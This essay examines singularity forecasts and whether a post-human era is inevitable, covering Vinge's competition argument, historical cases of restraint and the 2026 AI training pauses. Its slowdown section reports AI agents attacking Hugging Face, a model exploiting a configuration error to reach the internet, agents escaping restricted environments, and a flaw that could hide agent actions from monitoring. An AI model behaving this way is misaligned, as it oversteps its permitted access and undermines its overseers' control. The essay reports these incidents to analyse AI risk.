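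The statistician Cosma Shalizi and the economist Bradford DeLong argue that the decisive break has already happened. In a 2010 post, Shalizi wrote that the Singularity was the industrial revolution, or the "long nineteenth century", and that it was over by the end of 1918. He argued that this period already had the features people expect of a future singularity. In his account, technology grew so unpredictably that even geniuses couldn't extrapolate it, human life changed beyond recognition, and people merged their lives with machines. They also created vast, inhuman systems for processing information, in the form of markets and bureaucracies.

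DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, reprints the post and adds reasons from economic history. He says that before about 1800 the economy changed so slowly that a historian had to look across perhaps 500 years to see much happen, and that economic change has driven the rest of history since then. In the richest places, few people now farm, spin or dig, and those who do mostly control machines. Most people instead teach, nurse, entertain and organise one another. When he wrote, only about 10% of the world's population lived in countries with an average income above $20,000, so he expected everyone else to spend much of the next two centuries catching up.

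DeLong thinks one break matters more than all the others. Modis's method, by contrast, treats the industrial revolution as equal in importance to the invention of zero, and Kurzweil's charts give each event one dot. Modis needs the milestones to be equally important to calculate the date of the next one. DeLong may well be right, and if one event was far more important than the rest, the gaps between events tell us much less.

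Shalizi's comparison works better for some meanings of "singularity" than for others. The nineteenth century qualifies if the word means a change so large that people beforehand couldn't have imagined life afterwards. But Vinge meant the arrival of minds greater than ours, and in 1918 people still did the inventing. Shalizi himself says markets and bureaucracies aren't intelligent in the way we experience intelligence.

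DeLong also thinks we may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly. That is a forecast too, and we can't infer from one past break that there won't be another. By Roodman's figures, world output grew more than twice as fast between 1950 and 2000 as it had between 1820 and 1913, so even the end of the first break is debatable.

### What happened to the dated forecasts

Several writers have given dates that we can now check. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Gerald Hawkins, who divided history into periods based on information, used an equation to predict when humanity would make its next great "mindsteps". He expected one in 2021, followed by others at shrinking intervals until the series ended in 2053.

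| Forecaster | Year of forecast | What was supposed to happen | Date | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | Thought reaches the limit of its possibilities | 1921, or about 2025 | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine (more likely than not) | Within the twentieth century | Missed |
| Hawkins | 1983 | The next mindstep | 2021 | No agreed event |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
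| Kurzweil | 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Modis | 2012 | The next milestone | 2033 | AI in 2023, by his own count |

Kurzweil's book also made nearer-term predictions, including that in the 2020s, nanotechnology devices would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. Nothing close to that exists in 2026. He also expected computers to pass for human in conversation by the end of the decade, and that prediction looks much better.

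A missed date is evidence against whatever the forecaster used to calculate it. Modis's exponential curve implied infinite change by about 2023, which didn't happen, so the curve was wrong. Adams calculated his date directly from his rule about square roots, so that rule was wrong too. Good's missed date doesn't refute his argument for an intelligence explosion, because the date was a separate guess about how quickly engineers would succeed.

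A missed date would do less damage to Vinge's argument than to Kurzweil's. Fisher and Severini report that Vinge argued in 1983 that we could be more certain the Singularity would come than of the technical process that would bring it about. If the Singularity hasn't happened by the end of 2030, his timing will have been wrong, but someone could still expect it in 2060 for the same reasons. Kurzweil derives his dates from trends in computing, so if his 2045 prediction fails, he would have to show that one of the trends had slowed, or that he had misjudged how much computing power greater-than-human intelligence needs.

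A correct date wouldn't necessarily show that the method behind it was sound. Adams's alternative date of 2025 fell in the middle of an AI boom, but his square-root rule is still arbitrary.

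## Is a post-human era presented as inevitable, and is that justified?

Several forecasters present a post-human era as inevitable. Vinge wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, and Kurzweil, as Fisher and Severini note, has called it our "destiny". Bostrom says only that something like it is likely under certain conditions. The claim of inevitability rests mainly on the argument that nobody will stop because they would fall behind their competitors. In 2026 two of the leading AI companies paused or postponed some of their training, for periods ranging from eleven days to at least six weeks. These delays weaken the claim that nobody will stop, but they don't show that anyone can hold back for long.

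### Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge allowed that the Singularity might not happen. Machines might be unable to think, as the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued, or brains might be far more powerful than people assumed. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. But a few suspected that a single neuron does much more computing than was generally believed, in which case the brain might have been ten billion times as powerful as the computers of the day. Vinge returned to the subject in a 2007 talk, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

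Vinge saw no way to prevent the Singularity if it is possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or "even artistic" advantage, so forbidding such advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He made a similar argument against building safety rules into a machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the more dangerous version.

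The argument is powerful because it needs only one builder. Suppose ten organisations could each take the next step, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding back in any given year. The chance that all ten hold back is about 60% for one year and 0.6% for a decade. If inspections raised each organisation's yearly chance to 99.9%, the chance that all ten hold back would be about 90% for a decade but only 37% for a century. Vinge's case that somebody will eventually build such a machine is therefore stronger than his case that it will happen within thirty years. In practice, organisations do respond to one another's decisions, and treaties rely on this.

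Vinge's argument is also hard to reconcile with his view that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool. If its builders can't control it, they don't gain much by building it first, and a government in deadly fear of it would have a good reason to stop. Vinge could answer that nobody knows which step is the last safe one, and that every earlier step benefits whoever takes it. That reply seems right, and it makes his argument stronger for small advances than for the final one.

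A simple example shows what else he has to assume. Suppose each of two rivals values the outcome at 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only the other one races. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, then on average

holding back is worth 3*p*

racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better whenever *p*, the chance that the rival also holds back, is above one half, so rivals who can check on each other may well stop. But if racing alone is worth 4, racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 3*p* from holding back, and no amount of trust makes holding back the better choice. Vinge took it for granted that winning is worth more than mutual restraint.

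### Technologies that people held back

Governments have sometimes given up a technology that offered an advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But Vinge's argument is about whether a technology gets invented, not how widely it spreads, and restraint did not stop the first country from building a bomb.

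The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against them but secretly ran an enormous programme. Vinge was right that a ban may restrain only those who obey it, but the United States did not restart its programme even after it came to suspect Soviet cheating, evidently because the military advantage wasn't compelling enough.

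Biologists have held back too. Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have produced a cloned human baby in the three decades since. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, and as far as anyone knows, those colleagues complied. The following February, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules, and the experiments resumed.

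AI is harder to hold back than most of these technologies, partly because almost every improvement makes money. A cloned baby, by contrast, would give nobody much of an advantage. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track. Inspectors could also look for the huge data centres that the largest AI models need, which are difficult to hide. They would have much less to look for if researchers found ways to train equally capable models on small computers.

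### The slowdown of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories accepted Vinge's premise, writing that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. But they treated this pressure as a problem that people might solve, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

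OpenAI paused some of its work the next month, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Early tests suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber risk. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

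In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace. Later that month, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models.

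OpenAI resumed advanced AI training on 1 October, eleven days after pausing it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, the company cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found several ways out, which the company fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

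OpenAI paused training twice to fix its defences, and resumed once it was satisfied with them. The pauses set OpenAI back, but they don't show that it would hold back from developing a model it thought it could contain.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence because no incident forced it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would postpone pre-training of its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown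 in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time, though Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

The delay would also be small. If every AI company stopped all work for six weeks each year, four years of progress would take about four and a half years.

At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure about safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Claude reached the public the following March. This is a fair example of what Vinge predicted, since one company held back and another released first.

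### Limits on the restraint

Neither company proposes to stop developing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Regulators could also block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities.

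The same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. This directly rejects Vinge's claim that competition always wins, but it is so far only a promise. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

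OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. In the two-rival example, this means it doesn't know *p*. An agreement between companies to slow down together might also count as collusion under competition law. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman that the industry needs to slow down. Fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list pushback from President Trump, competition with China and the profit motive among the obstacles to a slowdown. However, the profit motive may also favor one. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, said a slowdown could suit the labs because each stronger model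 costs more, and investors would see a clearer path to profit if spending slowed.

Some people think the companies could do far more. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international deal. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

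Lifland's fallback shows that Vinge's argument is hard to escape entirely, because someone who rejects inevitability may still have to plan for a rival who won't stop. But the judgement that a rival won't stop is about particular governments in particular years, not technology in general, and diplomacy can change what those governments do.

### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly about views of history and much less about technical facts. They call people who expect this change "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics," and they divide each group by how sure its members are about the distant future.

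| Position | What its holders think | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | AI will inevitably transform society | Vinge in 1993, Kurzweil, Altman in 2021 |
| Weak transformationalist | It probably will, if certain conditions hold | Bostrom |
| Weak skeptic | Long-run forecasts are worth making, but these use the wrong model | Modis |
| Strong skeptic | Such forecasts are useless, or machines cannot be intelligent | The philosopher Margaret Boden, Searle |

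The positions differ on three questions. The first is whether a machine could be intelligent and whether we could tell. The second is how far back and how far ahead it makes sense to look. Daron Acemoglu, for instance, deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years. The third is whether innovation will keep outpacing obstacles. If new ideas arrive faster than new bottlenecks, the result is a singularity. If they arrive at the same rate, growth is steady, and if bottlenecks arrive faster, growth stagnates.

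Fisher and Severini say that none of the answers can be proved scientifically. This is too strong, at least for the question about innovation, because economists can compare growth models by how well they forecast, as Jones and his colleagues did. The question about machine intelligence may also matter less than it seems. If a machine designs better chips, the next machine will be faster whether or not Searle would call the first one intelligent. People rely so much on their beliefs about history here because the evidence is thin and slow to arrive, and more of it could change their minds.

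Altman seems to have changed his mind about inevitability. In a 2021 essay, he described the coming future as "unstoppable", but in November 2026 he was asking for limits on superintelligence.

### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general case against forecasts of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He used "historicism" to mean the belief that history follows laws of development that let us predict where it is going. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, but that nobody can predict scientifically what people will learn, because anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

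Popper also warned against mistaking trends for laws. A law holds whenever its conditions are met, whereas a trend lasts only as long as the circumstances that produced it. His example was population growth, which he said could continue for thousands of years and then change within a decade. Three years later von Foerster's group published their population curve, and the growth rate peaked within a few years of that.

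Popper's argument works better against detailed forecasts than against rough ones. In 1890 nobody could have described how the Wright brothers would steer their aeroplane, but it was reasonable to expect people would eventually fly, because birds did and engines were getting lighter. The human brain likewise shows that matter can be arranged to think. But nobody can know in advance how much remains to be discovered. The stars show that nuclear fusion works, for example, but engineers have been trying to build a fusion power station since the 1950s.

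Vinge partly agreed with Popper, since he thought our models would fail once minds greater than ours arrived. He claimed to foresee their arrival, but very little of what would follow.

Graeme Donald Snooks, who has written widely on long-run history, accused Kurzweil and others of historicism in a 2020 book on the singularity. Fisher and Severini report that he said their models couldn't support their conclusions, and that a more dynamic model was needed to explain the patterns they had found. Snooks differs from Popper, who would have objected even to better laws of history. Snooks published a book called *The Laws of History* in 1998, and he objects that the forecasters have extended a curve without explaining what drives it.

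A conditional forecast avoids much of this criticism. Bostrom claims that humanity will probably reach a posthuman condition if technological development continues and superintelligence proves feasible. In his 2009 paper he also conjectured that unless people effectively stop developing science and technology, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Neither claim implies that history must take that course. Popper himself accepted predictions of the form "if these conditions hold, this will follow", and thought they were common in the natural sciences.

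The conditions still need their own evidence, and a reader can easily forget them. Someone who thinks development has a 70% chance of continuing, and that superintelligence has an 80% chance of being feasible if it does, should put the chance of both at 56%. A book that spends its remaining chapters on what happens next can leave the impression that both conditions are certain to hold. That would be a fault in how people read the forecast, or perhaps in how it was presented, but it would not make the forecast itself historicist.

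### Old technologies and normal ones

Timelines of inventions can make the next one look inevitable because they mostly leave out the failures. The historian David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that historians should study the technologies people actually use, which are often old. The German army, for example, relied on huge numbers of horses in the Second World War. Its V-2 rocket appears in histories of the space age, but more people died making it than died in its attacks. Corrugated iron, which has housed a large part of the world's urban poor, rarely appears on a timeline.

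Edgerton also asks what people would have done without a given technology. The economic historian Robert Fogel had applied this test to American railways in 1964. He estimated that without them the United States would have been less than 5% poorer in 1890, because canals and wagons could have carried most of the goods. An invention can therefore be widespread without being indispensable, which makes it less plausible that it was a necessary stage in history.

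This is a good reason to distrust a sequence such as stone, steam, computer, superintelligence. It is a weaker argument against the idea of a post-human era itself, because people could go on using bicycles and corrugated iron for centuries after losing control of the future. Edgerton's history covers how long old technologies last, not who makes the decisions.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar approach to AI, rejecting technological determinism and expecting AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came some forty years later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish better AI methods from useful products,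 and both from the slow process by which organisations change how they work. They also think people can control very capable systems through auditing, monitoring and ordinary security, and that more and more human work will therefore consist of overseeing AI.

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied in July 2025 that people were adopting AI much faster than they had adopted electricity, and that doctors and lawyers were using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this in their essay, noting that in a 2024 survey about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for at most a few per cent of working hours. The critics' better point is that AI might speed up its own adoption, because a sufficiently capable system could perhaps redesign a factory around itself, which an electric motor can't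 do.

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint article in *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody developed "strong AGI", roughly a system that could do everything people can, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about when it might arrive. The agreement makes the normal-technology view much easier to test, but it also means the view describes the period before a post-human era more than it rules one out.

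The incidents of 2026 don't settle the matter. OpenAI's agents repeatedly got past its controls, which ought to worry anyone who expects ordinary security to be enough. The company then stopped, found the faults and fixed them, as the makers of an unsafe aircraft would. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official whom Huamani and Chan interviewed, wants AI companies to measure success the way airlines do, by how long they go without a crash. That is a normal way to judge a technology, and 2026 was a poor year by that standard.

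### Secular religion and ideology

Critics have long compared belief in the Singularity to religion, since both involve a coming event after which people escape death and the world is transformed. Kurzweil has at times encouraged the comparison, as when he answered "Not yet" to a documentary maker who asked him whether God exists.

The story's resemblance to religious hopes may explain why it appeals to people, but doesn't show whether it is true. Doctors have cured diseases that people once prayed to be rid of. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil admitted that his forecast resembled religious hopes in some ways, but said he had reached it by studying trends in technology, not by looking for a substitute for faith. If so, critics should examine those trends to judge the forecast.

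One version of the charge does bear on truth, because it is about how good the arguments are. In a 2012 chapter, Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues called belief in the Singularity "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith where it should rest on evidence. This criticism partly fits Kurzweil when he extends a trend in computing into a claim about the purpose of the universe, and anyone who keeps moving the predicted date without reconsidering the method. It hardly fits someone who gives a probability and says what would lower it.

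In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the pursuit of human-level AI on political grounds. The acronym stands for seven movements that they think drive this pursuit, including transhumanism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements use the hope of a magnificent future to excuse harm to people now, and that engineers should build task-specific systems that others can test.

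In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing form of transhumanism, objected that earlier versions of this argument lumped together groups with very different politics. The events of 2026 partly support their objection. Some people from the movements that Gebru and Torres describe now work at the leading AI companies, but others are among the most vocal advocates of stopping those companies. Shared intellectual ancestry also doesn't show that people today hold their predecessors' views.

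Still, the criticism can be fair about motives, since company leaders who say their product will remake the world benefit when people treat that future as settled. But people on all sides of the debate accuse others of bad motives. The investor Marc Andreessen has called people who warn about AI naive or self-interested, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has accused Anthropic of spreading fear so that regulation will protect it from competitors. These critics could all be right about someone's motives, but that would not show how soon machines will exceed us.

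A forecaster's motives matter more when the forecast depends on testimony. We can check a published proof without asking why someone wrote it. But when someone says that unpublished results have convinced them, we have to trust them, so it is relevant if they own shares in an AI company. Surveys of AI researchers are an intermediate case, because the respondents know the field well but chose it partly because they thought it would matter. We should give such testimony less weight, but not treat it as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

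### A belief that can make itself true

Belief in inevitability may also change the outcome. Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Anthropic, in an account of its founding quoted by Lawfare, argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. That is a reasonable response to the premise, but it also put another strong competitor in the race. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pushes others to race by racing to superintelligence itself to raise safety standards.

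Amodei answers that other companies copy good practices too, because they want to recruit the same people. Both effects are probably real, and it is hard to measure which is larger. In the example of the two rivals who prefer mutual restraint, each should do whatever it expects the other to do, whether that is racing or holding back, so either expectation would turn out to be correct.
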